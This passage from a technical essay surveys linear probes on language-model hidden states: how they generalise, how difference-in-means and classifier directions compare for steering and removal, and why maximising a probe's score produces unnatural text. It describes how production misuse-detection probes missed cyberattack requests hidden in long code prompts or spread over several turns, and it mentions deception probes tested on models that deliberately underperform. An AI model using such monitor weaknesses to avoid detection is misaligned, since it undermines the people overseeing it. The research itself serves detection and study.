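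Recent experiments have found such cues in real classifiers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained classifiers on 450 prompts to recognise requests that a model should refuse. In all four model families, the classifiers failed on harmless prompts that sound harmful, the way a question about how to kill a computer program might. The paper recommends comparing every classifier trained on hidden states with one given only the words of the text. The hidden states gave a clear advantage over the words on XSTest, a collection of prompts, but a much smaller one on OR-Bench, which was not used in training.

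*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used classifiers trained on hidden states from Qwen models to grade the writing of language learners. Average agreement with the official grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.587 on new texts from the training collections and 0.379 on texts from other collections. According to the paper, agreement probably fell because the classifiers relied on topic and language, which were correlated with the grades in the training collections.

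A classifier's mistakes can help expose this kind of cue. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gathered 50 false positives, trained a second classifier to detect what they had in common, and compared its direction with the first classifier's. It found that classifiers often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

### New lengths and formats

Averaging over all tokens protects against a misleading ending, but it fails when the label depends on a short passage in a long text. If a harmful request of 100 tokens has an average score of 5, and 900,000 tokens of harmless code have an average score of −1, the whole prompt's score is −0.999.

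Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem at Google and describe it in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts both for training and for choosing the thresholds. To make long test prompts, they put attack requests before, after or in the middle of large amounts of code. To count false alarms, they built harmless prompts in a similar way, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

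| How the classifier combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
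| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attention classifier takes a weighted average of the tokens and learns which ones to weight more heavily. This helped surprisingly little. The weights are exponentials scaled to add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so for 100 relevant tokens to have as much influence as 900,000 irrelevant ones, each relevant token needs 9,000 times the weight of an irrelevant one. The short prompts used in training don't require such a large ratio.

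Using the highest token score as the prompt's score avoids dilution but causes false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a token whose score is high by mistake. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger at least one 59% of the time. One version of the highest-token classifier raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts. A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and use the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single stray token and prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting the score of a harmful passage.

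Putting long prompts in the training set worked about as well as the windows, but training then took 22 times as much compute. No method was best on every kind of prompt. The ten-token windows, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, even though the training set included such conversations. The plain linear classifier missed 63%.

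The way a text is produced can also affect a classifier's accuracy. Schmaltz trained another classifier on true and false statements that came largely from templates, then tested it on statements written by a language model and checked by people. To a human reader, both sets look like simple factual sentences. On the new statements, 87% of the classifier's confident answers were right, but on the false ones only 40% were, based on about 20 statements. Nearly all the errors were false statements labelled as true, as would happen if all the scores shifted towards "true" while the threshold stayed fixed.

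Rewording a prompt can damage a model's answer without damaging the classifier's. The best-known test involves contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 as a way to find a direction for truth without labels. It takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a linear classifier on the two hidden states. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the two versions, training minimises

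(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the classifier from assigning a probability of one half to every statement.

Researchers trained CCS on ordinary prompts for five language models and then altered the prompts, for example by asking for a wrong answer or by mentioning one of the answers before the question. The most striking result came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When the prompt began by asking for an incorrect answer, the model's accuracy dropped from 85% to 27%, but that of CCS went only from 81% to 80%. Where the two disagreed on these prompts, CCS was right 86% of the time. On DeBERTa, a Microsoft model, however, mentioning the wrong answer first brought the accuracy of every method below 31%, including a classifier trained with labels. Classifiers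 trained with labels generally withstood the rewording better than CCS. The stability of CCS on UnifiedQA may have more to do with that model's hidden states than with the training method, because CCS was also stable on T5, the model from which UnifiedQA was made.

### Harder questions

In harder cases, the language model may be more uncertain about the answer, which brings the two classes closer together. Halving the distance between the class centres in the 32-label example would reduce accuracy from 98% to 84%, even with a correctly placed threshold. Better training of the classifier cannot recover information that the hidden states do not contain. It can help only where the classifier has learned from easy cases to rely on a cue that hard cases lack.

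In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) made questions harder and removed a cue at the same time. They trained each of eight open models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions to behave in two ways. The model answered correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice", and followed a rule that is often wrong if it contained "Bob". For Amazon reviews, Bob's rule was to call a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

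In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a classifier trained on them can learn to predict either. In Bob's prompts, the two answers often differ. The hardest test was to train a classifier on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and apply it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the correct answers, averaged over the eight models, as reported in the second version of the paper.

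| Source of the answer | Amazon sentiment | Average of 11 question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Difference in means | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| CCS | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| The model's own answers, Bob's hard questions | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| The model's own answers, Alice's hard questions | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The classifiers did better than the model's answers to Bob's questions, so the hidden states still contained information about the truth when the model was about to give a false answer. But they did much worse than the model's answers to Alice's questions. Much of the difficulty came from particular subjects. The difference-in-means classifier scored 0.91 on science questions but only 0.54 on modular arithmetic, where the model's own answers in Alice's prompts scored only 0.59. Training on easy questions alone reduced accuracy on hard ones only slightly.

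The choice of layer had a large effect. In the middle layers, classifiers tended to follow the correct answer even in Bob's prompts. In later layers, some of them followed what the model was about to output. Accuracy on Alice's easy questions did not reveal which would happen, since a later layer could do just as well there. Mallen and Belrose therefore chose the earliest layer whose AUROC on familiar questions satisfied

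AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5).

This rule gives up a little accuracy on familiar questions to avoid the layers nearest the output. CCS rarely followed Bob's answers in any layer. Its results on familiar questions predicted its results on unfamiliar ones well, but they were lower on average.

Classifiers have also transferred well to harder questions in mathematics. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a small non-linear classifier to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer, so that the model could stop early if not. A classifier trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with its threshold set on the same problems, did almost as well on the competition problems in OlympiadBench as a classifier trained on OlympiadBench itself. The gap was slightly larger when a classifier trained on competition problems was tested on school problems.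 Predicting whether the model's own reasoning will succeed may depend less on the type of problem than judging the content would.

### Training data and the choice of directions

Training on natural text seems to help more than training on a large amount of uniform text. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained regressors, which predict a quantity instead of a label, to estimate from hidden states how many tokens a model had left to write. It compared them with a baseline that always guessed the median length in the test dataset. Regressors trained on natural-language datasets beat this baseline in 29 of 44 transfers to another dataset, compared with 2 of 28 for those trained on synthetic tasks such as counting. Both of those successful transfers were from counting up to counting down. The difference is very large, although the transfers are not independent of one another.

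Extra training examples of a familiar kind help less on unfamiliar text. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained classifiers to detect spam email from the hidden states of Google's Gemma-2-9b, then tested them on new emails and on text messages. With at most ten examples of spam, adding 1,750 ordinary emails instead of keeping the training set balanced raised AUROC by 0.045 on new emails but only 0.012 on text messages. With 50 to 150 examples of spam, the addition made no difference on emails and lowered AUROC on text messages by 0.011. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, classifiers trained with the extra ordinary emails caught more spam emails but fewer spam text messages.

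Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o mini to write additional spam. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Increasing the number ten or twenty times made the classifiers worse, probably because they had begun to respond to the style of GPT-4o mini.

Restricting the directions a classifier can use may help when better data is not available. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. The directions with the largest weights seemed to reflect surface features of the training text. A classifier restricted to a few well-chosen principal components did nearly as well on the new data as one trained on that data.

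It is hard to choose the components without labels from the new data. Yoo and Skapars used a language model to judge, from the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, whether the component represented deception in general. On reports about insider trading, this method closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary classifier and one using the best achievable choice of components, but it closed only 25% on a dataset about models that deliberately underperform.

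A simpler approach, called whitening, is to rescale the hidden states before training so that they have equal variance in every direction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found that this can make classifiers rely much less on cues that happen to go with the label, without anyone having to identify the cues. It removes the advantage that a maximum-margin classifier otherwise gets from using simple, high-variance features. But similar rescaling made Buckmann and Hill's classifiers less accurate on familiar text, because it also gives more weight to directions that have little to do with the label. With only a few dozen labelled examples, whitening could therefore make a classifier rely on noise instead of a misleading cue.

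## Does the best separating direction carry the concept?

Even with enough labels to remove sampling error, a classifier's weight vector may not be the right direction for changing a hidden state. A good classifier uses the direction along which the two classes overlap least, but turning a negative review's hidden state into a positive one requires the direction from one class to the other. These directions differ whenever the components of the hidden states are correlated within each class.

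### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates, and that negative and positive reviews each follow a Gaussian distribution, with means at (0, 0) and (2, 0) respectively. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Such a correlation could arise if the second coordinate measured how emphatic the wording is, while the first rose with both praise and emphasis.

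The difference in means is δ = (2, 0). A classifier that uses this direction ignores the second coordinate. Its threshold lies one standard deviation from each mean, so it is 84% accurate.

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it cannot separate them by itself. But it helps to remove noise from the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the means 2 apart and reduces the variance to

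1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

The standard deviation is now 0.6, each mean is 1.67 standard deviations from the threshold, and accuracy is 95%, the highest any linear classifier can reach. This classifier's weight vector points along (1, −0.8), 39 degrees away from δ. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction is Σ⁻¹δ, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. As the number of labelled examples grows, logistic regression without a penalty approaches this direction too.

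Adding δ to the hidden state of every negative review moves the negative cloud exactly onto the positive one. Adding (2, −1.6), a step along the classifier's direction, raises the first coordinate by the same amount but takes the negative mean to (2, −1.6). Allowing for the correlation, this point is

√(1.6² / 0.36) ≈ 2.7

standard deviations from the positive mean, and only about 3% of positive reviews lie farther out. It corresponds to extreme praise in unusually flat language. The classifier's score gives no warning of this. The log-odds are 5.6 at the positive mean and 12.7 at the edited point, so the classifier is much more confident about the unusual hidden state than about a typical positive one.

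The angle between the classifier's direction and δ also depends on the units of the coordinates. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten changes δ to (20, 0) and the classifier's direction to (0.1, −0.8), because a coordinate with larger values needs a smaller weight to contribute the same amount to the score. Accuracy is still 95%, but the angle is now 83 degrees. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows this effect in a simulation with a scaling factor of 1,000. It recommends normalising the coordinates first, a step that people who train such directions often skip.

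In the original example, multiplying the classifier's weights, (1, −0.8), by the covariance matrix Σ gives (0.36, 0), which points along the difference in means, δ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the same relation holds for Fisher's discriminant in any number of dimensions. They take the idea from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues distinguished a filter, which extracts a signal from measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the measurements change with the signal. The classifier's weights are a filter, and the difference in means is a pattern.

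The difference in means is easiest to justify for matched pairs. If the positive and negative members of every pair differ by the same vector, averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that a classifier trained on the same pairs may only approximate the vector's direction. Real pairs also differ in other ways, and anything that consistently accompanies the label, such as a quoted star rating, becomes part of the difference in means.

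### A worst-case guarantee

In the example, the distance to the positive cloud shows which edit is better. An edit's effect on a model's output also depends on how later layers use the hidden state, which is usually unknown. In a post on editing hidden states, EleutherAI proves that when this is unknown, the difference in means is the safest direction, in a precise sense.

The proof assumes that the model reads some concept of its own with a linear predictor

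η(h) = β·h + α,

where β is unknown. This concept may differ from the one that people labelled. The predictor only has to be *admissible*, which means that it predicts the labels better than any constant score would. The loss must be convex. It must also never increase when a positive example's score rises or a negative example's score falls. Cross-entropy meets these conditions.

We first show that every admissible predictor has β·δ > 0. Suppose instead that β·δ ≤ 0, so positive examples score no higher on average than negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because this never lowers the positive scores or raises the negative ones. Every example now has the same score, so the original predictor was no better than a constant and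 was not admissible. Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 gives an admissible predictor after suitable rescaling and shifting.

Adding a step of length a along a unit vector u changes the model's prediction by a(β·u). If u points along δ, this change is positive for every admissible predictor. If u points anywhere else, the edit lowers the prediction of some admissible predictor, one with a small positive component along δ and a large component against the rest of u. The difference in means, δ, is therefore the direction that gives the best worst-case change in prediction.

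In the two-dimensional example, a predictor with β = (1, 2) would be admissible, because β·δ = 2. But a step along the classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), would change the model's prediction in proportion to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is the wrong way. This predictor would agree with the labels only 64% of the time, and no predictor that the classifier's direction pushes the wrong way can be more than 68% accurate in this example. The guarantee against wrong-way changes therefore matters most when the model's own concept only loosely matches the labels.

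The theorem also guarantees only the sign of the change, not its size, and a step along δ can have an arbitrarily small effect on an admissible predictor. If someone knew β, the most effective edit of a given length would be along β. The theorem covers only edits that add a vector, and it uses the true class means, not estimates from a few examples. The later layers of a real model are not linear, and the proof does not establish whether any text could produce the edited hidden state. If quoted star ratings correlate with the labels, a predictor that detects those ratings is also admissible, and an edit along δ raises its output.

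### Sentiment directions in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges and colleagues compared the two directions on sentiment, along with three others. They took hidden states at the adjective in their template film reviews and found a direction in each layer by five methods:

- the difference in means
- logistic regression
- the first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance
- K-means, which divides the hidden states into two clusters without using labels and joins their centres
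- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that exchanging hidden states along it changes the model's answer.

The researchers compared the directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small and found that they agreed closely. To measure causal effects, they used patching in Pythia-1.4b, exchanging one direction at a time. They tested this on template reviews with new adjectives and on 460 pairs of equal-length Treebank phrases, after dropping the 17% of Treebank phrases that the model misclassified. In the table, a flip means that the exchange reversed the model's answer. The flip rates are for each method's best layer, and the last column shows how often GPT-4's labels matched the most extreme scores on web text in GPT-2 small.

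| Direction | Cosine with logistic regression | Flips, template reviews | Flips, Treebank | Match with GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 86% | 16.8% | 89% |
| Difference in means | 0.99 | 82% | 17.4% | 80% |
| First principal component | 0.90 | 73% | 12.3% | 81% |
| K-means | 0.79 | 73% | 14.8% | 78% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 100% | 53.5% | 86% |
| Random | 0.005 | 0% | 0.6% | – |

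Logistic regression and the difference in means are almost equally effective at changing the model's answer. Their flip rates on the Treebank differ by about three pairs out of 460. On a finer measure, the shift in the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers, logistic regression does slightly better on the Treebank (31% against 28%) and the difference in means does slightly better on the template reviews (74% against 71%).

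Logistic regression was better than the difference in means at classifying sentiment. It matched GPT-4's labels more often and did better on 27 phrases with negations, such as "never fail". For these phrases, the researchers checked whether the score at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, as it should once the model has processed the negation. The sign changed in all the phrases with logistic regression and in 89% with the difference in means.

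The directions are probably nearly identical partly because of the training data. There are only a few dozen adjectives, while GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 coordinates, so both methods build their direction from the same few differences between examples. A penalty on the weights makes the directions even more similar. Directions trained on thousands of varied reviews might differ more.

All the directions had much less effect on Treebank phrases than on template reviews. DAS retained the most effect, and the directions generally transferred best near the middle layers. Letting DAS exchange two or three dimensions instead of one lowered its Treebank flip rate to 49% and 39% respectively, so the extra dimensions seem to have fitted the template more than sentiment in general. Even on the template, a single direction did not account for the whole effect. At the adjective and verb in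 GPT-2 small, across the group of attention units that handles the task, exchanging only the sentiment component flipped 58% of answers, while exchanging all components flipped 97%.

Tigges and colleagues also tried steering, adding increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction to the first layer while the model continued a very positive review. The continuations became steadily more negative and remained fairly coherent. The researchers were wary of this test because it can take hidden states outside their normal range, and they took its result seriously mainly because the exchange experiments supported the same conclusion.

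### Comparisons on larger datasets

Recent studies have found larger differences between the two directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. The difference in means and a linear classifier detected the concepts in new text about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940.

To evaluate steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, averaged 0.239 for the difference in means and 0.098 for the classifier. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength separately for each method, so a poorly chosen strength does not explain the classifier's low score. But both scores are low compared with the 0.894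 achieved by asking for the concept in the prompt. The training data may have made both directions worse, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma models wrote the negative ones, so the two classes could differ in style as well as in the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the two extremes as well. They used the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix and Σ is the covariance within the classes. A small λ corrects fully for the covariance, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), which is 92% accurate. In thousands of dimensions, Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

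The researchers studied sentiment in 2,000 Yelp reviews and truthfulness in answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering raised the odds of a positive next word. For truthfulness, they measured the gap in likelihood between the true answer and the best false one.

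A direction can appear to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. They calculated that change using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

In all six combinations of model and concept, classification was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering was best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference in means. Across ten depths in each model, the same order held in 59 of 60 combinations. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means.

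Sentiment at first looked like an exception. The direction that classified best had 99 to 111% of the steering effect of the difference in means, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better. But the classifier was trained on up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts were much shorter and ended differently, so Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test with directions computed from the steering prompts. The table shows steering effects as multiples of the effect of the difference in means.

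| Model | λ = τ, different texts | λ = τ, same texts | Best intermediate direction, different texts | Best intermediate direction, same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the same texts, the direction at λ = τ lost much of its effect, and intermediate directions kept their advantage only in Qwen. The best direction for classification also moved closer to the difference in means, to between 3τ and 32τ, but steering still worked best at larger λ. Truthfulness in Gemma was an exception. When both tasks used the same template, the direction at λ = τ had 1.3 times the effect of the difference in means, mainly because the difference in means had become much weaker.

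A simple calculation accounts for much of the gap. The directions at the classification end of the family had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, δ, and could move the hidden state only 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as δ within the limit on side effects. If only movement along δ changes the output, their effect should be roughly one to two thirds of δ's. Calculations like this correctly predicted the best steering directions in all six cases but underestimated the effect on sentiment, so some of the movement at right angles to δ must also have changed sentiment.

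These experiments used directions calculated from a formula, and a logistic regression trained on fewer examples than dimensions may not match any of them. The experiments also measured small changes in word probabilities, not the quality of whole texts.

The two directions can also nearly coincide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that the average cosine between them for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in the Llama model but 0.80 in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes overlap because it adjusts its direction to separate them better. In the two-dimensional example, however, this adjustment moves the edited hidden state away from the positive class. A more convincing advantage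 is that a classifier also has a threshold, which can show which tokens need steering.

A carefully tuned logistic regression classifies better than the difference in means. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose the regression's penalty separately for every layer, dataset and model. At the best layer of each of six models, logistic regression reached 93 to 95% accuracy on the Treebank, and the difference in means reached 89 to 93%. When the researchers repeatedly left out a fifth of the examples, the difference in means was more stable on average across layers, but the two were about equally stable at the best layers.

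Gao and colleagues also steered with their classifier and reached the target probability, usually 0.9999 or 0.0001, every time. This was almost guaranteed, because they used the classifier's own formula to calculate how far to move the hidden state. In a language model's ratings of the resulting film texts, the classifier controlled sentiment better than another method did. That method was not the difference in means, so the study does not show whether the classifier's direction steers better than the difference in means.

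### Removing a direction

Another way to test whether a direction carries a concept is to remove it from the hidden states. *Null It Out* (2020) reports that after the best gender classifier's direction is removed, a new classifier can often still detect gender, so the first direction did not hold all the information about it. The paper's method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore trains a classifier and removes its direction several times, as Ying and colleagues did to find their five truth directions.

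A model can still use a concept after a classifier's direction for it is removed. In an informal experiment, a researcher removed one classifier's gender direction from a middle layer of GPT-2. A new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's output hardly changed. The researcher then trained a second direction whose removal was meant to stop any linear classifier from detecting gender. Removing this direction lowered accuracy to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6.

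Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why the classifier's direction is a poor choice for removal. INLP usually trains a maximum-margin classifier, whose direction depends only on the examples at the edges of the two classes. Removing that direction makes the edges meet, but most examples of one class may still be far from those of the other.

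Removing the difference in means, δ, makes the two class means coincide. EleutherAI's proof shows that no linear classifier is then admissible, because an admissible predictor needs β·δ > 0 and δ is now zero. In the two-dimensional example, removing the direction (1, −0.8) still allows a new classifier to be 68% accurate, while removing δ leaves only the second coordinate, on which no classifier can beat chance.

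Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this on GloVe, a set of word vectors, using the 7,500 words closest to a male direction, the 7,500 closest to a female one and 7,500 neutral words. Removing the difference in means once was enough to stop linear classifiers from telling male words from female ones, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. INLP did better on some other measures, such as how well distances between words matched human judgments of similarity. But removing random directions after the difference in means produced the same improvements, so the improvements had little to do with gender.

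Neither method removed gender completely. A non-linear classifier could still recover it with 82% accuracy after the difference in means was removed and 85% after INLP. Outliers can also pull the mean away from most of a class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a multidimensional median that avoids this problem, but it takes too much computation to be practical for vectors of this size.

### What a successful edit proves

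Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a model that becomes more truthful when steered along a direction must store truthfulness there. They used Alpaca-7B, a model based on Meta's first Llama. Each of its 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which are units that gather information from other tokens in parallel. Following an earlier method, they trained a logistic regression on each head's output to distinguish true from false answers, picked the 16 most accurate heads, and added the difference in means between true and false answers to those heads' outputs. This made the model's answers more truthful without making them uninformative. The same kind of edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often had no noticeable effect.

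This result is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it looks, because the classifier's accuracy and the difference in means come from the same hidden states. Where the classifier does badly, the edit may just be poorly estimated. Wang and Veitch therefore trained on pairs of true and false answers to find the best possible edit at each location. The trained edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training that adjusted all the heads, but those at the random heads often worked equally well.

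Wang and Veitch tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as the full training, although the classifiers had not been very accurate at any of the five. A successful edit therefore shows that a change at that location can alter the model's behaviour, but it is little evidence that the model normally represents truthfulness there. The selected heads kept a small advantage in raising the probability of true answers in a multiple-choice test, but this advantage did not carry over to the answers the model wrote.

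Wang and Veitch's result is also a reason for caution about DAS, although they compared locations in the model rather than directions within one hidden state. DAS trains its direction to change the model's output, so its 53.5% flip rate on the Treebank may partly reflect that training. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and push hidden states outside their normal range, and they included simpler methods such as logistic regression as a check.

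## Why does maximising a score break a classifier that reads well?

A classifier can sort 98% of new reviews correctly, yet maximising its score can lead in a mostly irrelevant direction, partly because of sampling error. But maximising even a perfect classifier's score would lead away from ordinary text, because the score can rise without limit and does not measure how probable a text is.

### A score without a maximum

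The gradient of a linear score, which gives the direction and rate of its fastest rise, is w at every hidden state h. Gradient ascent repeats the step

h ← h + ηw,

where η is a small positive number. Each step raises the score by η|w|², so the hundredth step raises it as much as the first. The slope never flattens, and the procedure stops only when someone stops it. If the hidden state may move a distance r at most, the highest score is at h + r w/|w|, exactly at the limit. The choice of r therefore decides where the hidden state ends up, and the training reviews have no say in how far is too far.

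Maximising the logarithm of the probability p instead of the score changes the speed of the ascent but not its direction. The gradient of ln p is (1 − p)w, so at p = 0.99 the steps are a hundredth of their full length. People often rescale the gradient, which can undo this slowing. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which steered GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier, divides the gradient by a power of its own length.

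### What the classifier leaves out

A classifier estimates p(positive | text), the probability that a given text is positive. Someone who wants a positive review needs p(text | positive), which says what positive reviews are usually like. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(text | positive) = p(positive | text) × p(text) / p(positive).

Since p(positive) is the same for every text, this gives

p(text | positive) ∝ p(positive | text) × p(text).

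The classifier supplies the first factor, and the second is the probability of the text under an ordinary language model. Suppose the classifier gives "A warm and funny film." a probability of 0.99 and a jumble of praise words 0.9999, while a language model gives them probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻³⁰. Multiplying the two factors makes the sentence about 10¹⁸ times as probable as the jumble among positive reviews, whereas the classifier alone scores the jumble 0.0099 higher.

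The second factor, p(text), matters most when p(positive | text) is close to 1, as their logarithms show. Once p(positive | text) has reached 0.99, its logarithm can rise by only about 0.01 more, but the logarithm of p(text) can fall without limit. A procedure that maximised the sum of the two would soon stop making a text more positive if that made it less probable.

The raw score has no such ceiling. If the classifier is accurate, its score is the log-odds, and applying Bayes' rule to both classes gives

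s = ln p(text | positive) − ln p(text | negative) + constant.

The factor p(text) cancels out, so a text's score can rise even as the text becomes less probable among positive reviews, as long as its probability among negative reviews falls by a larger factor. Because the score measures how well a text distinguishes the classes, the highest-scoring text need not be typical of either.

Dathathri and colleagues start from the same decomposition. They warn that following the classifier's gradient alone soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier wrongly scores highly, because the text becomes improbable. Their method therefore also uses the original language model to keep p(text) high.

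### Climbing in 4,096 dimensions

The earlier example with 32 labels shows what happens when the direction is also wrong. The classes are spherical clouds whose centres are 10 standard deviations apart, and the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.40 with the true direction. Suppose ascent starts at the centre of the negative class.

The two centres are only 4.04 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction, so a step of that length produces the score of a typical positive review. But the step moves the hidden state just 4.04 × 0.404 = 1.63 along the true axis, or 16% of the way to the positive class. Most of the movement, 3.70 standard deviations, is at right angles to that axis.

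Scores in the table are scaled so that a typical positive review scores 1 and the threshold is 0. The exact classifier is the one that unlimited labels would produce.

| Step | Score | Distance covered between the classes | Movement at right angles | Label from the exact classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0% | 0 | Negative |
| 2.02 | 0 | 8% | 1.9 | Negative |
| 4.04 | 1 | 16% | 3.7 | Negative |
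| 12.4 | 5.1 | 50% | 11.3 | Undecided |
| 24.7 | 11.2 | 100% | 22.6 | Positive |

At a step of 4.04, the estimated classifier gives a probability of 0.9997 that the hidden state is positive, although the true odds against this are about 4 × 10¹⁴ to 1. Covering the whole distance takes a step of 10/0.404 = 24.7, which produces a score about 11 times that of a typical positive review. In general, if c is the cosine between the estimated and true directions, the score after covering this distance is 2/c² − 1 times the typical positive review's score. This ratio would be 4.3 with 100 labels and 1.1 with 3,200.

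After a step of 24.7, even the exact classifier labels the hidden state positive, with the same log-odds of 50 as at the centre of the positive class. But the hidden state is 22.6 standard deviations from that centre, in a direction unrelated to sentiment. The density of positive reviews there is e⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹¹¹, times the density at the centre. The density of negative reviews is also lower than at that centre by the same factor, so the log-odds do not change.

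More labels would correct the direction but would not stop the ascent. With the exact direction, a step of 10 from the negative centre reaches the positive centre, where the log-odds are 50. A step of 40 raises the log-odds to 350 but leaves the hidden state 30 standard deviations beyond a typical positive review.

### Ranking ordinary texts

Choosing the highest-scoring text from a pool uses the same faulty score but does much less damage. If a language model writes N texts, only those texts can be chosen, so the chance of picking a particular text is at most N × p(text). If the model would write a certain string of praise words once in 10³⁰ attempts, the chance of getting it by choosing from 20 texts is at most 20 in 10³⁰. Ranking therefore keeps the factor p(text) without anyone having to calculate it.

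In the worked example, the highest-scoring of 20 reviews from an even mixture of positive and negative ones is almost certain to be positive. Its expected score is about 1.8 times that of a typical positive review, but it is still an ordinary review. A program would have to search more than 10⁹⁴ positive reviews to find one that scores as high as ascent does with a step of 24.7.

Ranking has the opposite weakness, because it can only select from texts already in the pool. Among a million negative reviews, the highest-scoring one has an expected score 1.4 times that of a typical positive review. But on average it lies only 20% of the way along the true axis, so it is still a negative review, which the classifier has misjudged.

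Dathathri and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2, with people judging the results. Plain GPT-2 produced the requested sentiment in 19% of cases, compared with 42% when several samples were ranked, 40% with gradient steps and 74% with both. Fluency, rated from 1 to 5, was 3.5 for plain GPT-2, 3.7 with ranking and 2.8 with gradient steps, even though the gradient method included terms to keep p(text) high. When the goal was a topic defined by a list of words, such as space or religion, ranking raised the success rate only from 11% to 16%, while gradient steps raised it to 47%. GPT-2 often writes something positive or negative by chance but seldom writes about a particular topic, so a small pool of samples may contain no suitable text.

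### When the classifier is not linear

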